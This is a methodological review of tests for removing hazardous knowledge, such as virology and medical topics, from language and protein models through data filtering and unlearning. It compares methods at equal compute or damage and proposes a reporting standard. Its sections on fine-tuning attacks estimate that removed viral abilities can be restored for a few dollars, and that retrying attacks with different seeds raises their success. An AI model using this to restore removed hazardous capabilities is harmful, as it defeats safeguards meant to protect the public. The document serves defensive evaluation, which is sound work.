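A filtered model can beat an unfiltered one on general text because it sees more of the retained text in the same number of training steps. Glarou and Jaggi removed a fifth of their tokens, so with steps held equal, their filtered models saw 25 percent more retained text. The filtered models' loss on general web pages was 0.02 to 0.03 nats lower than the unfiltered models'.

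Shilov and colleagues found the same in their Wikipedia experiment, where both filtered models beat the unfiltered one on general knowledge. But the extra text can't fully explain the weak filter's 10 percent gain in compute, because that filter removed only 3.7 percent of the tokens, which left room for about 4 percent more text on other subjects. The filtered model may also have used capacity that would otherwise have gone to biology, or the conversion from loss to compute may have enlarged a small error.

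The compute penalty for SGTM, the paper's own method, depends on the reference model. On general knowledge, SGTM did as well as an unfiltered model trained with 5 percent less compute. The weakly filtered model had nearly reached SGTM's level after 8,500 of its 9,689 steps, so relative to that model the penalty was around 12 percent.

Token filtering does worse than document filtering when both methods train for the same number of steps. Other pages replace those a document filter removes, but a token filter leaves hidden or masked words in the text, and the model uses compute on them without learning to predict them. In the largest model that Glarou and Jaggi trained with token filtering, a fifth of the training tokens were hidden or masked. Its loss on general web pages was 0.06 nats higher than without filtering, probably partly because of the lost training signal. Matching the number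 of tokens the model learns to predict would favor token filtering more, but the developer would have to pay for the extra compute.

Another option is to give every model one pass over its training text. Shilov and colleagues did this in their experiment with English and Spanish stories. Filtering removed nearly all the Spanish stories, so the filtered model trained for only about half as many steps as the SGTM model. It still reached the SGTM model's final level of English after 80 percent of that run, using about 40 percent of the SGTM model's compute.

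Training each model for one pass through its data is a fair rule if the developer has a fixed supply of text and plenty of compute. Training each model for the same number of steps is fairer if compute is scarce and more text is available. The two rules gave such different results here because half of the stories were in Spanish. For a subject that makes up 0.25 percent of the data, they give almost the same result.

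When the classifier is imperfect, the one-pass rule also puts filtering at a disadvantage, because each English story wrongly labelled as Spanish shortens the filtered model's training. SGTM still processes the story and trains its deletable weights on it. In these tests, SGTM's disadvantage in English shrank as the classifier got worse, which may be partly because the filtered model had a shorter training run.

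### Equal damage

A developer can nearly always remove more of a model's knowledge of a subject by accepting more damage to its other abilities. Some researchers therefore adjust the methods until they do about the same damage, then compare how much knowledge each one removes or how well the removal holds up under retraining.

Glarou and Jaggi compared token filtering with DETER, their method of suppressing a subject during pretraining. In their smallest model, with 113 million parameters, they looked for the filtering rate that raised the loss on general web text by as much as DETER did. Removing 15 percent of tokens raised it by 0.02 nats, the same as DETER. They kept this rate for the next two model sizes.

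The match holds for general web text but not for every other subject. In the same small models, DETER raised the loss on biology questions by 1.01 nats, and token filtering raised it by 0.80. On general exam questions, DETER raised the loss by less than token filtering did, 0.10 nats compared with 0.16. To match the methods on biology, the researchers would have had to weaken DETER or strengthen the token filter, and either change would probably have narrowed DETER's lead.

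The changed settings in the largest model made the methods less closely matched. DETER raised the loss on general web text by 0.01 nats, compared with 0.06 for token filtering, so it could probably have used stronger suppression without raising that loss more than token filtering did.

Glarou and Jaggi trained RMU on the same number of medical tokens as DETER, about 410 million for the largest model. They searched a large grid of RMU settings and, among those that caused acceptable damage, kept the one that resisted fine-tuning longest. They also accepted more damage to performance on general text from RMU than from DETER. These choices favour RMU, which makes DETER's advantage over it more convincing.

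The comparison between DETER and the filtered model doesn't adjust for DETER's 2 percent of extra compute, leaving that to future work. Training the filtered model for 2 percent longer would improve its general performance slightly, but the extra compute is very unlikely to explain why DETER took many times as much data to retrain as the filtered model.

The reported losses are all relative to the unfiltered model, which understates how much DETER itself raises the loss. DETER trains on filtered text, and filtering alone lowers the largest model's loss by 0.02 nats. DETER's reported rise of 0.01 nats is therefore about 0.03 nats when compared with filtering alone.

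Shilov and colleagues compared resistance to fine-tuning using filtered models from partway through training, so that general knowledge was roughly matched between methods. They took the weakly filtered model after 8,500 steps and the strictly filtered one after 8,000, when both were slightly worse than SGTM on general knowledge. This needs no extra pretraining, but it is a little unfair to filtering because the learning rate was still falling at those points. A filtered model whose training was planned to stop there would probably have been better.

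Varying the strength of each method and plotting removal against damage is more informative, because readers can then compare the methods at whatever level of damage they would accept. Rathi and Radford did this for token and document filters by changing how much text each removed. Glarou and Jaggi did it for DETER by changing the strength of suppression, and found that beyond some point stronger suppression mostly added damage. Each point on such a curve needs its own pretraining run, which is probably why both pairs stopped at 521 million parameters and compared their largest models at only one or two settings.

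## Testing whether removal lasts and what else is lost

Methods that do equal damage to the rest of a model can still differ in how easily an attacker can restore the removed capability. Most of the studies therefore include a recovery test, but they give the attacker different amounts of data, stop at different points and measure the attacker's effort in different units. The table shows the result for the largest model in each study, except that the GRAM figures are for a model with 800 million parameters.

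| Study | Data the attacker gets | Finish line | Unit of cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proud and Fram | 8 Perl examples | Half of the lost Perl ability | Examples | All five single-layer edits failed |
| Roland and colleagues | About 0.5 million tokens per subject | None, the budget is fixed | None | Forget score rose from 0.54 to 0.63 |
| Glarou and Jaggi | As many medical papers as it takes | Unfiltered model's loss on such papers | Tokens | 2.09 million for DETER, 0.10 million for filtering |
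| Rathi and Radford | As many medical papers as it takes | Unfiltered model's loss on such papers | Share of pretraining compute | Token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as RMU |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 305 million tokens of biology papers | None, the budget is fixed | Steps and tokens | Still below the unfiltered model |
| Maiwald and colleagues | The removed viral proteins | Unfiltered model's average score | Compute and dollars | At most 24 exaFLOPs, or $79 |

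The amount of text in an attack is a poor guide to how much training the attack involves. The GRAM attack used about 1/600 as much text as the Deep Ignorance attack but repeated it up to 200 times, so the model could process about 105 million tokens per subject, roughly a third of the Deep Ignorance total.

### Robust in steps, cheap in dollars

The protein study's rates make it possible to price the other attacks. At those rates a dollar buys about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations, so an attack that trains N parameters on T tokens costs roughly:

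dollars = 6 × N × T / (3 × 10¹⁷)

| Attack | Tokens processed | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| DETER, 1.03 billion parameters | 2.09 million | $0.04 |
| GRAM, 800 million parameters, one subject | up to 105 million | up to $1.70 |
| Deep Ignorance, 6.9 billion parameters | 305 million | $42 |
| Protein model, 3 billion parameters | 0.8–1.3 billion | $47–79 |

These figures leave out data, failed attempts and the attacker's time. They also cover different degrees of recovery, so they can't be used to rank the defences. But they show that a large ratio can mean little in practice. For example, DETER's twentyfold improvement over filtering raises the computing cost from about a fifth of a cent to four cents.

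O'Brien and colleagues call the Deep Ignorance models' resistance to fine-tuning state-of-the-art because it was more than ten times that of earlier safeguards. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the same safeguard would cost less than $100. They read the reported 17 hours on two H200 processors as the total for four fine-tuning runs, which makes one run close to 10 processor-hours, or $50 at $5 an hour. If each run took 17 hours, one would cost $170. The calculation in the table suggests that an attacker with efficient software could complete a run for about $50.

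The $50 attack restored only part of the missing knowledge, since the filtered models were still noticeably below the unfiltered one when it ended. The cost of restoring the rest is unknown, but ten times as much training would cost only about $500.

The estimate also assumes that the attacker already has a suitable dataset. O'Brien and colleagues guessed that collecting one could cost tens of thousands of dollars, hundreds of times more than the computing. If they are right, filtering could seriously hinder an attacker who has to collect the data but barely hinder one who finds a ready-made collection online. For viral proteins, the data is free and already sorted, so an attacker would pay mostly for computing.

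An attacker may not need all of the data that was filtered out. When Maiwald and colleagues left retroviruses out of the fine-tuning data, performance on the other viruses recovered at a similar cost. Full fine-tuning also made their filtered 650-million-parameter model 1.87 percentage points more precise than the unfiltered one at predicting which parts of viral proteins touch.

### Fixed and proportional budgets

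Roland and colleagues use the same half a million tokens against models of every size. They describe this attacker as limited, and expect even filtered models to recover some capability if the attacker has much more data or compute. The fixed budget makes it easier to compare methods at one model size, but it exaggerates how much robustness improves with scale.

Suppose the number of tokens an attacker needs grows with model size N as N^b. Under compute-optimal training, the pretraining data grows in proportion to N, so:

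part of the attack that a fixed budget pays for ∝ N^(−b)

share of the pretraining data that the attacker needs ∝ N^(b−1)

If b is between 0 and 1, both quantities fall as models grow, but they suggest opposite conclusions. Suppose b = 0.5 and the model is 100 times larger. The attacker needs 10 times as many tokens, so a fixed token budget covers only a tenth as much of the attack, and the larger model looks more robust. But the pretraining data has also grown 100-fold, so the tokens needed are only a tenth as large a share of it, and by that measure the larger model looks weaker. The attack also takes 1,000 times as much compute.

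In GRAM's scaling experiment, the attack had a fixed budget. It raised the forget score by 0.39 at 50 million parameters but by only 0.03 at 5 billion, where the attack was about a hundred times smaller relative to the baseline's text on each subject. The small gain in the largest model may reflect the attack's smaller relative size as much as the model itself. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that this trend is expected for that reason. The forget score before the attack also improved with scale, which the fixed budget can't explain.

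A proportional budget has its own problems, because the supply of virology papers available to an attacker doesn't grow with the size of the model. The share of pretraining is useful for comparing recovery with training from scratch, but someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know the absolute size of the attack. The best solution is to plot recovery against attack size. Glarou and Jaggi came close to this by continuing their attacks on the two largest models to 0.08 percent of pretraining, far past the endpoint, and found that DETER's advantage over token filtering on medical questions disappeared.

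### Does recovery take a larger share in larger models?

Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining compute to recover medical capability. Maiwald and colleagues report the opposite for predicting hidden amino acids, and note that the two results conflict. If the share falls with scale, removal is relatively easier to undo in larger models, which are the ones developers worry about most.

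Rathi and Radford trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so larger models got more text. Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on 315 billion tokens, which is about 2,100 per parameter for the 150-million-parameter model and 105 for the largest. The table gives two ratios for each model: the tokens needed for recovery divided by the actual number of pretraining tokens, and the same figure divided by the number of pretraining tokens at 20 per parameter.

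| Parameters | Tokens needed for recovery | Share of the actual 315 billion | Share at 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.26–0.39 billion | 0.08–0.12% | 9–13% |
| 650 million | 0.92–1.05 billion | 0.29–0.33% | 7–8% |
| 3 billion | 0.79–1.31 billion | 0.25–0.42% | 1.3–2.2% |

The share rises between the smallest and largest of these models when calculated with the actual denominator, but falls with the compute-optimal one, as Rathi and Radford found. The tokens needed grew two- to fivefold while the models grew 20-fold, which puts b between about 0.23 and 0.54, a range in which both findings can be true. The evidence for a rise between the two largest models is weak because their ranges overlap.

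The different training budgets are large enough to explain the conflict, but this doesn't prove that they do. The figures in the last column are right only if recovery would take as many tokens after a much shorter pretraining run, and it probably wouldn't, because the gap between the filtered and unfiltered protein models was still growing when training stopped. The 20-token rule would cut the smallest model's training by a factor of 105 and the largest model's by only about 5. That could make the smallest model much easier to restore, which could flatten the decline or even reverse it. The rule also comes from text models and may not suit protein models.

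The DETER experiments suggest that there may also be a real difference between text and proteins. Glarou and Jaggi used the same subject and 20-token rule as Rathi and Radford. Their filtered models needed 0.13 million tokens to recover at 113 million parameters and 0.10 million at 1.03 billion, so the number didn't rise, and the share fell about twelvefold.

Maiwald and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for their result. Larger filtered models learned faster per fine-tuning step, but they started further behind the unfiltered model, and the larger gap outweighed the faster learning. For medical papers, faster learning may have outweighed the gap. Neither group has separated the effect of the schedule from the effect of the subject, which they could do by training protein models under the 20-token rule or text models on a fixed amount of data.

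### Small changes that alter the verdict

The result of any recovery test may depend on the random seed. TAR, the defence trained against simulated attacks, had held up well on average, but some of the same attacks broke it when Qi, Wei and colleagues reran them with different seeds in their durability study, without changing the model or the attacker's resources.

Attempts cost a few dollars each and an attacker can discard the failures, so the best run is a better measure of the threat than the average. An attack that works one time in five has a 67 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, and an 89 percent chance in ten. Glarou and Jaggi average over three attack seeds, so their token counts may slightly overstate what a patient attacker needs, though they do let the attacker use the fastest learning rate and schedule they found. Roland and colleagues likewise keep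 the point in each attack at which the model predicts the removed subject best, so training for too long doesn't make the defence look stronger.

A small change to the attack's training schedule also weakened TAR. A defence that disrupts one training recipe can do well in tests against that recipe and still fail against another. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison, citing the amount of computing it needs and these findings of fragility and side effects. That seems reasonable, but their "more than ten times" figure therefore compares filtering with circuit breaking, not with every published defence.

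A recovery test can also fail because the attack is too weak. Proud and Fram therefore require an attack to work on a strong baseline before they treat its failure elsewhere as evidence that removal lasts. In one film-director experiment, their attacks restored less than half of what ordinary RMU had removed, so Proud and Fram didn't attack the more targeted edit.

### Testing the nearest subject

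Researchers also need to know what else the model lost in the removal. General benchmarks are a poor test of this, because an average over many unrelated subjects can almost completely hide damage to a subject closely related to the removed capability.

The version of DETER with shared optimizer averages is an extreme case. At 113 million parameters, its loss on biology abstracts was 25.6 nats higher than without any filtering, even though its loss on general web text was 0.01 nats lower. Keeping separate averages reduced the biology increase to 0.57 nats, with nearly the same general loss and the same resistance to fine-tuning, so the two versions would have looked equal without a biology test.

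Smaller differences also matter. At 521 million parameters, DETER and RMU both raised the loss on general web text by 0.04 nats, but on biology questions DETER raised it by 0.70 nats and RMU by 1.01 nats.

A useful measure of selectivity is the rise in loss on the nearest subject divided by the rise on the removed one. In a set of runs with a different optimizer, DETER at 113 million parameters raised the loss by 0.75 nats on both biology abstracts (the nearest subject) and medical papers (the removed one), so by this measure it wasn't selective at all. At 224 million parameters, the rises were 2.02 and 8.11 nats, a ratio of about a quarter. Selectivity can evidently change a lot with model size, so a small pilot experiment may overstate or understate how selective a method is on a larger model.

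The protein study does not separately report loss on non-viral proteins that resemble viral ones. Its widest filter removed 1.9 million proteins because of this resemblance, about 3.9 percent of the database. Average loss on the non-viral test sample changed by at most 0.006 nats. But if the sample contained the same proportion of look-alikes and loss on the other proteins stayed the same, loss on the look-alikes could have risen by about 0.15 nats. That is nearly as large as the same filter's effect on viral proteins at 650 million parameters.

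### Setting a tolerance and testing it

A claim of "no noticeable damage" means little unless researchers define how much damage would be noticeable. Proud and Fram's limits for their Perl edits, such as a rise of less than 0.05 nats on general text, are a good example. Researchers should set such limits before they see the results, because afterwards they may be tempted to choose limits that their method happens to meet.

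A limit in nats can also be looser than it appears. With the compute ratio's formula, a starting loss of 2.0 and an exponent of 0.10, a rise of 0.05 nats gives:

(2.00 / 2.05)^(1/0.10) ≈ 0.78

In this example, a model could pass after losing the equivalent of 22 percent of its training. A limit of 0.02 nats would allow a loss of about 10 percent.

The usual significance test checks whether the data rule out zero change, so a small or noisy experiment easily produces "no significant difference". An equivalence test instead requires evidence that any change is small. The researchers choose a tolerance δ and test whether the data rule out both a rise and a fall larger than δ. At the 5 percent level, this requires the whole 90 percent confidence interval to lie between −δ and +δ. Maiwald and colleagues used this test for the loss on non-viral proteins, with a tolerance of 0.02 nats.

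Their other results show why the distinction matters. On three sets of mutation measurements from the virus family that includes dengue, filtering lowered agreement by 0.294. The 95 percent interval ran from −0.614 to +0.025, so the change wasn't statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the ability survived. At 3 billion parameters, precision at predicting contacts in non-viral proteins rose by 0.60 percentage points. That change was highly significant because the test covered 1,403 protein chains, but it is too small to matter much.

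Most claims about retention in the text studies are weaker than what an equivalence test would establish. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found no significant drop on general tests, and Rathi and Radford saw no noticeable degradation on most retained subjects. Multiple-choice exams need many questions to support a stronger claim. With 450 questions and accuracy near 50 percent, the 90 percent interval for the difference between two models is about 5.5 percentage points either way. Ruling out a change of 2 percentage points would take at least 3,400 questions. Comparing the models' answers question by question would reduce that number, because the same questions are usually hard for both.

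### Skills, not only scores

Loss takes little compute to measure and works in small models, but it can miss a broken skill, as it did in the Perl experiments. Multiple-choice accuracy has a similar weakness, evidently because choosing among four answers takes much less ability than working one out. TAR lowered the model's MMLU score only moderately but nearly eliminated its ability to solve school mathematics problems.

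Rathi and Radford argue that existing unlearning tests either require abilities that appear only in large models or test knowledge of facts instead of skills. For small models, Glarou and Jaggi measure the probability the model assigns to the text of the correct exam answer. This gives a usable signal when accuracy is near chance, but it doesn't show that the model can produce the answer unaided.

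Removal should also preserve a model's ability to learn other things. A model that resists retraining on virology might resist retraining on everything, which would make it useless to people who download models to adapt them. Proud and Fram tested this for one kind of edit by teaching eight invented facts to the edited models and the original. The edited models learned five and the original learned six. This rules out a total loss of the ability to learn, but eight facts are too few to detect moderate damage.

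Restoring a removed ability can also damage the abilities a model retained. When Maiwald and colleagues restored the viral ability of their 650-million-parameter models, the loss on non-viral proteins rose by 0.011 to 0.026 nats, a larger change than filtering had caused. Someone trying to restore a model's ability to do one step of a project might likewise damage the general skills that the other steps need, so it would be useful to measure both the restored ability and those general skills after an attack.

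### Reporting the whole trade-off

A single result shows a method's tradeoff between removal and damage at only one setting, so a method tested at a poor setting could lose to a worse method.

The curves can also cross, or a method can do better on one measure and worse on another. In the smallest DETER model, suppressing only the medical tokens gave 2.43 times the resistance of filtering, while suppressing whole documents gave 3.05 times. Both raised the general loss by 0.02 nats, but suppressing only the tokens did less damage to biology relative to medicine. A developer of an open-weight model might prefer to suppress whole documents for the extra resistance, while a company serving biologists on its own machines might prefer to suppress only the tokens to preserve more biology.

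Rathi and Radford summarise some of their curves by the area under each one, divided by the area for the unfiltered models. This helps rank many classifiers, but the area includes levels of damage that no developer would accept, so readers still need the curves themselves.

### A short reporting standard

Each of these requirements addresses a weakness in at least one published test:

1. **State the cost in full.** Give the amount of distinct data, the tokens processed, the compute and the degree of recovery. The estimate of under $100 for Deep Ignorance treats a partial recovery as a complete one.
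2. **Attack with several budgets at every model size.** GRAM's fixed half-million tokens become a weaker attack as the models grow.
3. **Report the attacker's best run.** TAR's average concealed attacks that worked.
4. **Show that the attack can break a weak safeguard.** In the Gradient Sealing test, RMU survived an attack on a model whose RMU edit had elsewhere failed after ten examples.
5. **Include a task in the finish line.** DETER's 521-million-parameter model matched the unfiltered loss on medical papers while still doing much worse on exam questions.
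6. **Report the nearest retained subject separately.** The Deep Ignorance tests of general ability left out virology and medical genetics, where harmless knowledge was most at risk.
7. **Set a tolerance first, then test for equivalence.** Anthropic's filtering experiment reported only that drops weren't significant.
8. **Test working skills in the exact file that people will use.** In early runs at Reflection, the saved models had lost much of the unlearning effect seen during training.
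9. **Plot removal against damage.** DETER's largest model has one main setting, which differs from the one used at smaller sizes.
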